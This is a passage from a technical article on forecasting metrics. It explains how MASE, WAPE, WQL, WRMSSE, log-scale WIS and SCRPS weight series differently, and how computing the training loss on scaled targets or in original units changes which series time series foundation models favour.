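and likewise WQL = (a ÷ Y) × SQL. The factor a ÷ Y is the same for every model, so the pooled and scaled versions must rank the models identically. They must also show the same percentage differences between them. If one model's MASE is 8% lower than another's, so is its WAPE.

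At the top level of the M5 data, the only series is total sales, so MAE, MASE and WAPE always rank entries the same way. Hewamalage and colleagues repeatedly split the products into two halves, ranked the same entries on each half's total, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.71 for all three metrics.

If WAPE and MASE rank two models differently on one series in one window, either the evaluation script has a bug or the two metrics were computed on different forecasts, such as the mean for one and the median for the other.

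*WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with data from four simulators of very different scales, calculates WQL and WAPE separately for each target. A plain average of such scores gives Mᵢ a weight of aᵢ ÷ Yᵢ, the series' typical change relative to its level, so volatile series count for more than steady ones. If two series both average 100 and have seasonal errors of 2 and 40, the second has 20 times the weight. Dividing each score by a baseline's score on the same series removes this difference in weight too, because aᵢ ÷ Yᵢ cancels.

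Choosing between these two per-series divisors can matter nearly as much as choosing between pooling and scaling. Hewamalage and colleagues also calculated WAPE one series at a time, and the resulting ranking of the M5 entries had a correlation of only 0.73 with the ranking by MASE.

### Changes over time within one series

Researchers often test a model on several windows of the same series, moving the starting date forward each time. Shchur and colleagues use up to 20 windows for datasets with fewer than ten series, because a single window would give too little evidence. The seasonal error can differ between windows, since each new window has more history behind it. Stepka and colleagues recalculate this error for each window from the full preceding history, but they pool all windows before dividing when they compute WQL. The identity therefore applies to windows as well as to series, and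 a single growing series is enough to produce a conflict.

Suppose a company's sales average 100 units in the first test window and 400 in the second, and the seasonal error grows from 10 to 40. Model A has a MASE of 1 in both windows, while Model B has 0.8 in the first and 1.1 in the second.

| | Absolute error, window 1 | Absolute error, window 2 | Average MASE | Pooled WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
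| Model A | 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| Model B | 8 | 44 | 0.95 | 10.4% |

MASE favours model B, while the pooled WAPE favours model A. Calculating WAPE in each window and then averaging gives 10% for A and 9.5% for B, which agrees with MASE. They agree because sales and their seasonal error grew by the same factor, so a ÷ Y stayed at 0.1 in both windows. Using one fixed seasonal error for both windows would also remove the conflict, but MASE would then agree with the pooled WAPE in favouring model A.

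This effect is usually weaker than the one between series, because the seasonal error is averaged over the whole history and so changes slowly. In Stepka and colleagues' tests on GIFT-Eval, a widely used forecasting benchmark, the windows cover at most roughly the last tenth of a dataset's shortest series. Even if a series' typical changes became ten times larger at the start of that tenth, its seasonal error would only about double by the end. The forecast errors would probably grow much faster, so the late windows would have a high MASE and dominate the plain average as well.

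Changes within a single window cannot make MASE and WAPE conflict, because both metrics add up the absolute errors of all the steps before dividing. If sales jump halfway through the window, the errors after the jump dominate both metrics equally.

Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos on one window per series, the last H observations, and calculated the metrics separately for each dataset. Growth over time within a series therefore could not make the weighted and scaled versions of a metric conflict. Differences between series in the same dataset still could, and Ansari and colleagues note that these differences can be large.

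## How much large series should count

MASE counts a corner shop and a supermarket equally, while WAPE can give the supermarket hundreds of times the weight. Any weighting implies a view about which errors matter most, so neither metric is a neutral default. Forecasters have defended equal weights, weights that grow with the size of the errors, and weights based on money.

### The case for equal weights

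One reason for equal weights is that a series' size often depends on an arbitrary unit, as with the flour recorded in kilograms or grams. Mancuso, Piccialli and Sudoso (2020), in *A machine learning approach for forecasting hierarchical time series*, average MASE over groups of series because it is scale-free and so comparable between series. One of their datasets has daily sales of 118 pasta products at an Italian grocery store, and in the average over products, a slow seller counts as much as the most popular spaghetti.

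Another reason to weight series equally is that the outcomes in a benchmark are already in the past, so its series stand in for others that people will want to forecast later. If each series is one trial of the model, a large series is no more informative than a small one. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) make this assumption explicit in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, where they suggest that forecasts for different places and periods may provide similar amounts of information about a forecaster's skill. Equal weights then use all the trials, whereas a pooled metric may depend mostly on a few large series.

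But the number of series can be as arbitrary as the unit. If a shop starts recording a shirt's sales separately for each of ten colours, the shirt gets ten times the weight in a plain average. The M5 competition's Walmart data has 42,840 series, and all but 154 describe a single product, either nationwide, in one state or in one store. A plain average would give less than 0.4% of the weight to those 154 series, which include each department's total sales and the store totals that a manager needs to plan deliveries.

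The argument about unseen series is also incomplete, because it shows why a benchmark should contain many kinds of series but not how a future user will want to add up the errors. A retailer with 500 shops that appear in no benchmark may still care more about errors at the large ones.

### The case for adding up errors

In *A Trainable Reconciliation Method for Hierarchical Time-Series*, Burba and Chen (2021) argue that a scale-free metric may not match what a business cares about. Larger errors usually cost more, whatever the scale of the series. A thousand unsold loaves cost a bakery chain about a thousand times as much as one unsold loaf, even if they come from a branch that normally sells 5,000.

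In simple cases, pooled metrics rank models exactly by cost. If every loaf too many or too few costs 50 cents, the total cost is 50 cents times the total absolute error, so WAPE ranks the models by cost. If a missed sale costs 90 cents and an unsold loaf costs 10, the total cost in dollars equals the total quantile loss at level 0.9. WQL averages over several levels, so it only approximates such a cost.

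In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) mostly argue against letting a few observations dominate a score, but they make an exception for disease counts by county. If a county of 10,000 people counts as much as a county of a million, each resident of the smaller county has 100 times the weight of a resident of the larger one.

Adding up errors across series makes sense only if an error of one unit costs about the same in every series. A hardware wholesaler that is 1,000 screws short has a smaller problem than one that is short of a single engine.

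Because pooling can also make small series irrelevant, Burba and Chen use a compromise, the mean logarithm of absolute error (MLAE). It replaces each absolute error e with log(1 + e) before averaging. An error of 1 becomes 0.69 and an error of 1,000 becomes 6.9, so the larger error counts about ten times as much instead of a thousand times.

The choice between MASE and MLAE changed some results in comparisons of methods for making forecasts add up across a hierarchy. One comparison used 772 series of electricity consumption in New York State. Optimal combination, which adjusts the forecasts at all levels together, had a MASE of 3.08, while forecasting only the state total and splitting it by historical shares had a MASE of 0.96. But optimal combination had the lower MLAE, 0.060 against 0.074. The ranking may have reversed because an adjustment that is small in megawatt-hours can be huge relative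 to the usual changes of a small series.

MLAE can also give a better score to a forecast with a higher expected absolute error. Suppose a shop will sell 0 units with probability 45%, 10 with probability 10%, and 20 with probability 45%. The median forecast, 10, has the lowest expected absolute error, at 9 units, compared with 10 units for a forecast of 0. But its expected MLAE is 2.16, compared with 1.61 for a forecast of 0. The logarithm shrinks large misses so much that a forecast that is exactly right 45% of the time scores better than one that is never off by more than 10 units.

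### Revenue weights in the M5 competition

The organisers of M5 combined scaling with weights based on money. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, describe a two-step calculation. The first step calculates the RMSSE of each series:

RMSSEᵢ = √(mean squared forecast error ÷ mean squared daily change in the history)

The forecast errors cover 28 days, and each product's history starts with its first sale. Many products sell nothing on most days, so the organisers squared the errors to favour forecasts of average sales over forecasts close to zero.

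The second step is a weighted sum over all series:

WRMSSE = Σ wᵢ × RMSSEᵢ

Each series' weight wᵢ is proportional to its dollar sales in the last 28 days of the history. The dollar sales at each of the 12 levels of aggregation add up to the same company total, so each level gets a twelfth of the weight. The single series for total sales therefore counts as much as the 30,490 series for individual products in individual stores combined. Makridakis and colleagues saw no obvious reason to weight the levels unequally, since M5 did not concern one particular decision.

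In an example with a single level, a shop sold 4,000 pencils at $0.50 and 40 coffee machines at $200 in the last 28 days, for revenues of $2,000 and $8,000. The weights are the products' shares of total revenue, 0.2 and 0.8. The root mean square daily change in sales is 50 pencils and 2 coffee machines.

| | Pencil error | Machine error | Pencil RMSSE | Machine RMSSE | Sum of errors in units | Plain average of RMSSE | WRMSSE |
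|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 42.0 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Model B | 50 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 51.6 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Adding up the errors in units favours model A, the plain average is a tie, and the revenue weights favour model B.

Revenue weights also solve the problem of arbitrary units. If the shop counted pencils in boxes of ten, the price per unit would rise by the same factor as the number of units fell. Revenue and RMSSE would stay the same, so WRMSSE would too.

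Makridakis and colleagues chose these revenue weights to identify methods valuable to a retailer, which most needs accurate forecasts for the series that bring in the most money. The earlier M competitions all weighted series equally. According to *M5 Forecasting* (2024), a set of HKUST course slides, a parallel M5 contest for quantile forecasts applied the same revenue weights to each series' scaled quantile loss.

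However, WRMSSE does not measure the dollar value of the errors. Suppose two products both sell for $10 and bring in the same revenue, but daily sales typically change by 5 units for one and 20 for the other. An error of 5 units is worth $50 for either product, but it gives an RMSSE of 1 for the steady product and 0.25 for the volatile one, so it counts four times as much for the steady product. WRMSSE is closer to a measure of how much a method improves on the naive forecast, with more weight on products that bring in more revenue. Revenue is also only a rough guide to what errors cost, because unsold strawberries go to waste while unsold batteries can be sold later.

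### Epidemics and the logarithm

Public health agencies face a similar choice when they compare forecasts of an epidemic. Many use the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. The WIS is the average of the doubled quantile losses over all the levels in a forecast, without dividing by the size of the series. With many evenly spaced levels, it approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores a whole predictive distribution. Both scores are in the units of the data, such as cases or deaths.

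Large places and epidemic peaks dominate averages of scale-dependent scores such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), even when the forecasts there are good. If outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the forecast is exactly that distribution, the expected CRPS is σ ÷ √π, or about 0.56σ. Even a perfect forecaster therefore gets a higher (worse) score where outcomes are more uncertain, and in an epidemic, uncertainty grows with the number of cases.

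Bosse and colleagues measured how strongly the weighted interval score (WIS) increases with the size of the forecast in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from many research teams. They used forecasts from seven models for 32 locations over 92 weeks. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, the WIS grew roughly as the median forecast to the power 0.877. A place with ten times as many expected cases therefore had about 7.5 times the score. From 10 expected cases to 100,000, the score rose about 3,200-fold.

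Bosse and colleagues then applied log(x + 1) to every forecast quantile and outcome and computed the WIS again. On the log scale, the error depends on the ratio of forecast to outcome, so forecasting 110 cases when there are 100 gives about the same error as forecasting 11,000 when there are 10,000. The expected scores for 10 and 100,000 cases now differed only by a factor of about 2, and the score for 10 cases was now higher.

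The log scale also suits the way infections spread. If cases grow exponentially, the error on the log scale is the error in the average growth rate times the length of the forecast. Suppose a place has 1,000 cases now and will still have 1,000 in two weeks. One model forecasts that cases will halve to 500, and another that they will double to 2,000. The two forecast growth rates are equally far from the truth, so the errors on the log scale are the same size, although the second error is twice the first in raw cases.

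Scoring the forecasts for Germany on raw counts gave a lot of weight to May 2022, when the forecasts missed a peak and kept rising while cases were already falling. Scoring them on the log scale gave much more weight to July 2021, when they missed an upswing while cases were still low. Dividing all of Germany's errors by one historical constant, as MASE does, would have changed Germany's weight relative to other countries, but errors at its peaks would still have outweighed errors at its troughs.

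The transformation mostly preserved the models' ranks on any single forecast, but their relative scores changed considerably once Bosse and colleagues averaged over many dates and places. The two scales agreed less at longer horizons. So the rankings changed more because forecasts were weighted differently than because each one was scored differently. The Hub's own ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, came first of the seven on both scales. For cases, ILM-EKF and the Hub's simple baseline model moved the most. ILM-EKF improved because it often overshot, which the log scale penalizes less. The baseline got worse because it often gave zero cases a substantial probability, and a range that extends down to zero is extremely wide in relative terms.

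Adding 1 before taking the logarithm avoids the logarithm of zero, but the choice of constant also affects how much large places count. When Bosse and colleagues added 0.001 instead, the smallest places had the most weight. When they added 101,630, ten times the median number of cases, the weights were much like those for raw counts.

Bosse and colleagues transform the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. This order keeps the score "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Taking the logarithm of a finished score breaks this property. In one of their simulations, the true value of a spread parameter was 1, but the logarithm of the CRPS was best for a forecast that put it at 0.9. MLAE also takes the logarithm last, which is why it led to the odd result in the shop example.

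According to Bosse and colleagues, Bracher and colleagues consider it desirable for places with many cases to dominate the score, because those situations matter most for public health. Bosse and colleagues reply that officials may care especially about when cases start to rise from a low level. Since both concerns are legitimate, they recommend using the log scale alongside raw counts. They also had to remove some erroneous forecasts, less than 0.2% of each model's total, because these influenced the averages too much. This supports their view that scoring only on raw counts is risky.

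### Weighting by uncertainty

Two observations can be equally large but differ in how hard they are to predict. Sales in the week before Christmas may be much more uncertain than sales in an ordinary week, and an average CRPS gives more weight to the uncertain week. Bolin and Wallin examine this problem for individual observations, whether they come from the same series or different ones.

A score is locally scale-invariant if getting the centre or spread of a forecast wrong by a given small fraction of the true standard deviation σ worsens the expected score by the same amount whatever the value of σ. For the CRPS and the absolute error, this loss is proportional to σ, and for the squared error it is proportional to σ².

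The definition compares losses because requiring the score itself to be the same at every scale would be too strict. A score that met that requirement could not reward narrower forecasts, which are more useful as long as they are right.

SQL only partly solves this problem, because it uses the same divisor for Christmas week as for any other week in the test period.

Bolin and Wallin propose the scaled CRPS (SCRPS). Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast distribution and y the outcome. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, the two scores are:

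- CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ × E|X − X′|
- SCRPS = E|X − y| ÷ E|X − X′| + ½ × log E|X − X′|

Here E is the average over draws from the forecast. E|X − y| is the typical distance between the forecast and the outcome, and E|X − X′| measures the forecast's uncertainty. The SCRPS divides the first by the second, so it penalizes a miss less when the forecast was more uncertain. The logarithm adds a penalty for wide forecasts. Without it, a forecaster could lower the ratio by always claiming to be very unsure.

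Suppose the sales of two shops follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 100. Model A is exactly right about the large shop but states twice the true standard deviation for the small one. Model B makes the same mistake for the large shop and is exactly right about the small one. Bolin and Wallin's formulas for normal distributions give these expected scores, averaged over the two shops:

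| | Average CRPS | Average SCRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts | 28.49 | 2.21 |
| Model A (wrong about the small shop) | 28.54 | 2.28 |
| Model B (wrong about the large shop) | 33.07 | 2.28 |

Doubling the forecast's standard deviation raises a shop's expected CRPS by 0.092σ, which is 0.09 for the small shop and 9.2 for the large one. It raises the expected SCRPS by 0.137 for either shop. Model A makes this mistake for the small shop and model B makes it for the large one. By average CRPS, model A is almost perfect and model B is clearly worse, although their relative errors are the same.

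A score that relies on a few uncertain observations is also worse at identifying the right model. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 steps, in which calm and turbulent periods alternated, and compared the true model with versions whose spread was slightly wrong. The true model scored better considerably more often under the SCRPS than under the CRPS. In pedestrian counts from 227 street segments in Stockholm, leaving out about 20 of the observations with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS but changed the SCRPS much less.

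The SCRPS requires some uncertainty in every forecast, so it cannot score a point forecast or a set of simulated outcomes that are all equal. Its values are also hard to interpret. Multiplying a series by a constant c adds ½ × log c to every model's score. This makes the score depend on the unit but leaves the differences between models unchanged. Bosse and colleagues prefer the log scale partly because they find its errors easier to explain.

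### Which decision each weighting serves

| Decision | Suitable weighting | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model for series not yet known | Equal weight per series | MASE, SQL |
| Plan stock or capacity where each unit costs about the same | Errors added up in that unit | WAPE, WQL |
| Choose a method for a retailer whose products differ in price | Weight by revenue | WRMSSE |
| Detect an outbreak while cases are still low | Relative errors | WIS on the log scale |
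| Check stated uncertainty in both calm and turbulent periods | Weight independent of uncertainty | SCRPS |

A single organisation may face several of these decisions. A hospital network that plans its total number of beds should add up its forecast errors in beds, because a missing bed counts the same in a large city as in a small town. If each hospital has to manage with its own staff and cannot send patients elsewhere, errors relative to each hospital's capacity are more informative, because a shortage of 10 beds is much more serious for a hospital with 20 beds than for one with 1,000.

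Developers of a time series foundation model don't know who will use it or what those users' errors will cost, so equal weights are a reasonable starting point. A company choosing between such models can run them on its own past data and weight each error by what it would have cost, which is better than relying on any published weighting.

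## Where the training loss is computed, and which metric it favours

Most time series foundation models divide each series by its own scale before passing it to the network. If the code reverses this division before computing the training loss, the loss gives more weight to series with larger values, and the model can end up trained mostly on those series even if nobody intended it. Computing the loss before reversing the division avoids this weighting.

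### One training step

The usual method of scaling is reversible instance normalization (RevIN), which dates from 2022. One training step on one stretch of a series goes as follows:

1. Compute an offset c and a scale b from the history, usually its mean and standard deviation.
2. Subtract c from each value in the history and divide by b.
3. Feed the scaled history to the network, which returns a scaled forecast ẑ.
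4. Compute the loss. For a loss on scaled targets, the code also scales the outcome, z = (y − c) ÷ b, and compares z with ẑ. For a loss in original units, it converts the forecast back, ŷ = b × ẑ + c, and compares ŷ with y.
5. Compute the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each parameter, and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss.

As published, RevIN computes the training loss in the series' original units. Computing it on the normalized values instead would take about one line of code. Users of the finished model would not notice the difference, because both versions convert their forecasts back to the original units.

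Which values to compute c and b from is a separate choice. Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026), in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*, computed them from the whole training window, from its first part, or from all values up to the current point. Using the whole window, which includes values the model is supposed to predict, gave the lowest training loss but not the best forecasts.

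### How scale becomes a weight

Suppose one bakery sells about 20 kg of bread a day with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and another sells about 200 kg with a standard deviation of 10 kg. Their scaled histories are identical, so the network makes the same scaled forecast for both of, say, 1.5. The bakeries then sell 22 kg and 220 kg, both of which have a scaled value of 2. The forecasts were 21.5 kg and 215 kg, so the errors are 0.5 kg and 5 kg. The table shows the gradients with respect to the scaled forecast, without their signs.

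| Loss | Computed in | Loss, b = 1 | Loss, b = 10 | Gradient, b = 1 | Gradient, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | scaled targets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute error | original units | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Squared error | scaled targets | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error | original units | 0.25 | 25 | 1 | 100 |

The model's relative error is the same for both bakeries. But when the loss is computed in original units, the larger bakery's gradient is 10 times as large under absolute error and 100 times as large under squared error.

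Stepka and colleagues derived the general rule in October 2026. The offset cancels when the code subtracts the forecast from the outcome:

y − ŷ = (b × z + c) − (b × ẑ + c) = b × (z − ẑ)

The error in original units is therefore b times the scaled error. For many losses, multiplying the error by b multiplies the loss by a fixed power of b, written bᵖ. The power p is 1 for absolute error and quantile loss, and 2 for squared error. It follows that

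loss in original units = bᵖ × loss on scaled targets

The gradient has the same factor, because b depends only on the history and not on the model's parameters.

Models train on batches of windows, and the gradient for a batch is the average of its windows' gradients. When the loss is computed in original units, this average weights each window by bᵖ, where b is the window's scale and p is 1 for absolute error and 2 for squared error. If nine series have a scale of 1 and a tenth has a scale of 100, and the model is equally wrong about all ten on the scaled axis, the tenth series supplies 92% of the total weight under absolute error and 99.9% under squared error.

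The weights can also change over time within a single series. If a growing company's sales have a scale of 10 in an early window and 40 in a late one, the late window has 4 times the weight of the early one under absolute error and 16 times under squared error.

### When rescaling the data changes nothing

A loss on scaled targets passes the second of the three tests from earlier, in which each series is multiplied by its own constant. Stepka and colleagues prove this as a theorem. Its main condition is that the scaling method is scale-equivariant: multiplying a series by a positive constant k must multiply both c and b by k. The scaled values then stay the same, because

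(k × y − k × c) ÷ (k × b) = (y − c) ÷ b

The network receives the same inputs and targets as before, so every loss and gradient is unchanged. If the initial parameters, batch order, optimizer state and random numbers are also the same, every update is identical and training produces the same model. With a loss in original units, by contrast, recording a shop's flour in grams instead of kilograms would multiply that series' gradient by 1,000 under absolute error and by a million under squared error.

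The condition holds when a series is scaled by its mean and standard deviation, its minimum and range, or its median and interquartile range. Code often adds a small constant to b to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the invariance approximate. If the constant is 0.00001, a series with a standard deviation of 0.00001 is divided by twice its standard deviation, while one with a standard deviation of 1,000 is hardly affected. The rule for bᵖ does not need this condition, because it holds for any divisor the code uses.

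Even when all series have equal weight in the loss, an erratic series can produce larger gradients than a smooth one, and the model may take longer to learn it.

After the usual scaling, Chronos-2 applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses extreme values much as a logarithm does. An error of 0.1 after this transformation corresponds to 0.1 scaled units near a scaled value of 0, but to about 1 near a scaled value of 10. Computing the loss in original units instead therefore changes the weight of extreme values within each series as well as the weight of each series.

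### Why likelihood losses escape

Some models predict a whole probability distribution and train on its negative log-likelihood, which is low when the outcome had a high predicted probability. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the loss is, up to a constant,

log σ + (y − μ)² ÷ (2σ²)

Now write the prediction in scaled form, with σ = b × σ̃ and μ = b × μ̃ + c. The loss becomes

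log b + log σ̃ + (z − μ̃)² ÷ (2σ̃²)

Ahmed, Krompaß and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* that the scale of a series does not affect the gradient for Moirai, a foundation model with a likelihood loss. A large series has larger errors, but the model also predicts a wider distribution for it, and the loss divides the error by the width. If the series and its predicted distribution are both scaled by a factor b, then b cancels from this fraction and leaves only the term log b, which has no gradient because it does not depend on the parameters. The scaled CRPS works in a similar way.

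The original Chronos avoids the weighting by a different route, since its cross-entropy compares tokens that already represent scaled values.

### The metric that each loss resembles

Quantile loss in original units, averaged over N series, is (1/N) × Σ Qᵢ. WQL multiplies the same sum by a different constant, so a model that minimises one on a given dataset also minimises the other. Quantile loss on scaled targets is (1/N) × Σ (Qᵢ ÷ bᵢ). SQL has the same form but divides by the seasonal error aᵢ instead of bᵢ. The same holds for absolute error, with WAPE in place of WQL and MASE in place of SQL.

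If a and b are roughly proportional, each loss and metric multiplies a series' scaled error by some power of that series' scale, so we can describe the loss or metric by that power.

| Training loss or metric | Power of the scale |
|---|---|
| Any of these losses on scaled targets | 0 |
| MASE, SQL | 0 |
| Absolute error or quantile loss in original units | 1 |
| WAPE, WQL | 1 |
| Squared error in original units | 2 |

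Squared error in original units favours large series even more strongly than WQL does.

How close a and b are to proportional depends on the series. For independent, normally distributed noise, the seasonal error is about 1.13 times the standard deviation. Now suppose a swimming pool's monthly visitors vary smoothly between 400 in winter and 2,000 in summer, and each month differs from the same month a year earlier by about 50. The standard deviation is then about 570 and the seasonal error about 50, so SQL gives an error on this series about 11 times the weight that the training loss does.

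The weights matter when the network cannot fit every series exactly. Suppose four products have the same scaled history, so the network must give them the same scaled forecast. Three have a scale of 1 and a next scaled value of 1. The fourth has a scale of 10 and a next scaled value of 2.

| Scaled forecast for all four | Total absolute error, scaled | Total absolute error, original units |
|---|---|---|
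| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |

Training on scaled targets produces a forecast of 1, and training in original units produces a forecast of 2. If the seasonal errors equal the scales, training on scaled targets gives the better MASE (0.25 against 0.75), and training in original units gives the better WAPE.

Such compromises can arise in practice because scaling removes information. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a signal that levels off at a maximum. Two windows can look identical after scaling even though only one is about to reach the limit.

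Forecasters can also give large series more weight deliberately. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, introduced a neural forecasting model at Amazon, where a few products sell vastly more than the rest. They trained it with a likelihood loss and worried that best sellers would appear too rarely in training for the model to learn their behaviour, which can differ from that of slow sellers. Accurate forecasts for best sellers may also matter more to the business. So they picked training windows with probability proportional to each product's scale, defined as 1 plus its average sales.

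Suppose 9,900 products each sell 1 unit on average and 100 products each sell 999. The best sellers supply 1% of the training windows if every product is equally likely to be picked, and about 83% with DeepAR's sampling. On average, this sampling has the same effect as multiplying each product's gradient by its scale, so it acts like a loss with p = 1. It should also make the updates less noisy than multiplying the gradients would, because the best sellers appear often with ordinary weights instead of rarely with very large ones.

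### What published models do

Stepka and colleagues surveyed 24 time series foundation models. Nine of the papers state where the loss is computed. For the others, they inferred it from the paper's description in seven cases and from released code in five, leaving three unresolved. Of the 21 classified models, 14 compute the loss in original units and 7 compute it on scaled targets.

Probably fewer than 14 models train with size weights. Two of the 14, Lag-Llama and the original Moirai, use likelihood losses, so computing the loss in original or scaled units makes no difference to their gradients. YingLong and Timer-S1 divide the quantile loss by the mean absolute outcome, which would remove much of the weighting if done separately for each series. Moirai-2.0 is counted among the 14 because its paper suggests that the loss is computed in original units, but its released code suggests scaled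 targets.

Forecasting libraries also differ in the scale on which they compute the loss. PyTorch Forecasting computes absolute error and quantile loss in the original units, while NeuralForecast computes them on scaled targets. None of the four libraries in the survey documents the choice or lets users change it. Two people could therefore train the same architecture with a loss of the same name and get models that favour different series.

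### Two controlled tests

To isolate the effect, Stepka and colleagues trained a small transformer on three artificial sine waves with scales in the ratio 1 : 3.2 : 10. They used squared error, so computing the loss in original units weighted the waves in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100, and the model learned the largest wave about 50 times faster than the smallest. When they computed the loss on scaled targets, the model learned all three at a similar pace.

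Two further runs in original units ruled out other explanations. The gap disappeared when all three waves had the same amplitude, so the small wave was not simply harder to learn. Rescaling the overall gradient to a fixed length at every step did not remove the gap, because a single factor for the whole batch cannot change each wave's share of the gradient.

The same reasoning applies to Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts each parameter's step size to the typical size of its gradient. Adam cancels a factor common to all series but not the differences between them. In the experiment, it narrowed the gap from about 50-fold to about 10-fold. The largest wave reached a set accuracy in about 10 steps, the middle one in about 20 and the smallest in about 105. On scaled targets, all three took about 10 steps.

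The second test used real data from eight datasets, including electricity, road traffic, taxi trips and wind farms. The researchers put all the datasets on a common scale and then multiplied four of them by 10. They repeated this for 15 different choices of four datasets, and again with the other four multiplied instead, so each dataset appeared equally often at both scales. For each dataset, they compared the average validation error during training at scale 1 and scale 10, measuring the error on scaled values.

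| Loss (squared error) | Average error at scale 1 | Average error at scale 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On scaled targets | 1.96475 | 1.96478 | under 0.002% |
| In original units | 2.5925 | 1.8990 | −26.8% |

When the loss was in original units, multiplying a dataset by 10 made the model learn that dataset faster, even though it added no information. This happened for all of the eight datasets except wind farms. With only eight datasets, the statistical evidence for the average effect is moderate (p = 0.042). The result on scaled targets matches the theorem's prediction almost exactly. The two rows are not comparable because the runs in original units used a learning rate about 50 times lower to offset their larger gradients.

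### Training four models both ways

These tests show that the weighting exists, but not how much it matters in a full-sized training run. The paired training runs behind the earlier reversals on monthly series give a better idea. Stepka and colleagues trained PatchTST and small versions of the newer Chronos-2, Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 from scratch on 73 datasets. Each pair of runs shared the same initial parameters, batches and learning rate, and differed only in where the loss was computed.

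They then tested the models on six benchmarks: the M1, M3 and M4 competitions, a tourism competition, grocery sales from the Favorita chain, and GIFT-Eval. Scaled targets gave a lower MASE in all 24 comparisons and a lower WQL in 21. The comparisons are not fully independent because GIFT-Eval also contains the M4 series.

The next table gives the plain average of the percentage changes over the six benchmarks when the loss is computed on scaled targets instead of in original units.

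| Model | Training loss | Change in MASE | Change in WQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | quantile loss | −16.2% | −7.1% |
| Moirai-2.0 | quantile loss | −7.1% | −3.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | squared error | −14.0% | −15.3% |
| PatchTST | squared error | −35.8% | −23.9% |

The improvement in MASE is expected from the matching weights. The improvement in WQL is more surprising, especially for Chronos-2 and Moirai-2.0, whose quantile loss in original units has nearly the same weights as WQL.

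A likely reason is that a few large series make the gradient noisy. Suppose the logarithms of the scales have a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example of the effective number of series. A typical batch of 512 windows then counts as roughly 40 equally weighted windows under quantile loss in original units, and only two or three under squared error. Quantile loss in original units is the right objective for WQL, but each training step effectively uses far less data. Stepka and colleagues likewise suspect that scaled targets make training more stable. When trained in original units, TimesFM-2.5 became less accurate for the first 25,000 of its 80,000 steps, then recovered.

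Scaled targets also helped outside forecasting. The researchers trained MOMENT, a model that fills in hidden stretches of a series, and scaled targets lowered its median error relative to the seasonal naive error from 1.42 to 0.69.

### The three exceptions

In three of the 24 comparisons, scaled targets improved MASE but worsened WQL.

| Model | Benchmark | WQL, scaled targets | WQL, original units | Change in WQL | Change in MASE |
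|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | M1 | 0.133 | 0.119 | +11.7% | −21.3% |
| Moirai-2.0 | M1 | 0.174 | 0.164 | +6.6% | −5.2% |
| Moirai-2.0 | M4 | 0.110 | 0.107 | +2.9% | −5.4% |

All three involve models trained with quantile loss, which most resembles WQL when it is computed in original units. Scaling the targets moves these models away from WQL's weights. For TimesFM-2.5 and PatchTST, scaling changes the power from 2 to 0. WQL's power of 1 is halfway between, so neither way of computing the loss has an obvious advantage.

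This explanation is inferred, and Stepka and colleagues did not test it. Their more detailed results fit it fairly well. Splitting the benchmarks by sampling frequency gives 24 comparisons per model. Scaled targets worsened WQL in 3 of them for Chronos-2 and in 7 for Moirai-2.0, but in none for TimesFM-2.5 or PatchTST. Two of Moirai-2.0's seven repeat M4 results inside GIFT-Eval. The largest increases in WQL were all on monthly series, including 11.0% for Chronos-2 and 9.5% for Moirai-2.0 on GIFT-Eval.

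Two models of each type, however, are too few to separate the effect of the loss from other differences between the models. The WQL of TimesFM-2.5 and PatchTST is really a WAPE, so it leaves out the outer quantiles. For Chronos-2, changing the loss also altered the weight of extreme values. For Moirai-2.0 on the monthly M1 series, the increase of 0.019 in WQL is no larger than the typical variation between training runs, so that exception may be due to chance.

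Two of the detailed comparisons went the opposite way. On M4's hourly series, scaled targets raised PatchTST's MASE by 10.0% and lowered its WAPE by 6.7%. On M1's yearly series, they raised TimesFM-2.5's MASE by 3.9% and lowered its WAPE by 13.6%. The matching of weights does not predict either result, but both increases in MASE are about as large as the variation between runs, so they may be due to chance.

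### Smaller models and other studies

The effect is much weaker for models trained on narrower data. Stepka and colleagues also trained five standard neural forecasters on the M1, M3, M4 and tourism series, with a separate model for each sampling frequency. Scaled targets lowered MASE in 16 of 20 comparisons and WAPE in 15 of 20, but the average improvements were only 1.9% and 1.1%. When the results were split by frequency, scaled targets helped less consistently, lowering MASE in 49 of 75 comparisons and WAPE in 43.

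These models trained on absolute error, so the loss in original units weighted errors the same way WAPE does, yet it led to slightly worse WAPE overall. The gap was probably narrowed because, for every run, the researchers kept the version of the model with the lowest validation error in original units, which favoured a good WAPE in both sets of models. In some cases, the choice of method mattered more than where the loss was computed. On M3, exponential smoothing, a classical statistical method, had a MASE of 1.48, while the best neural model had 1.64.

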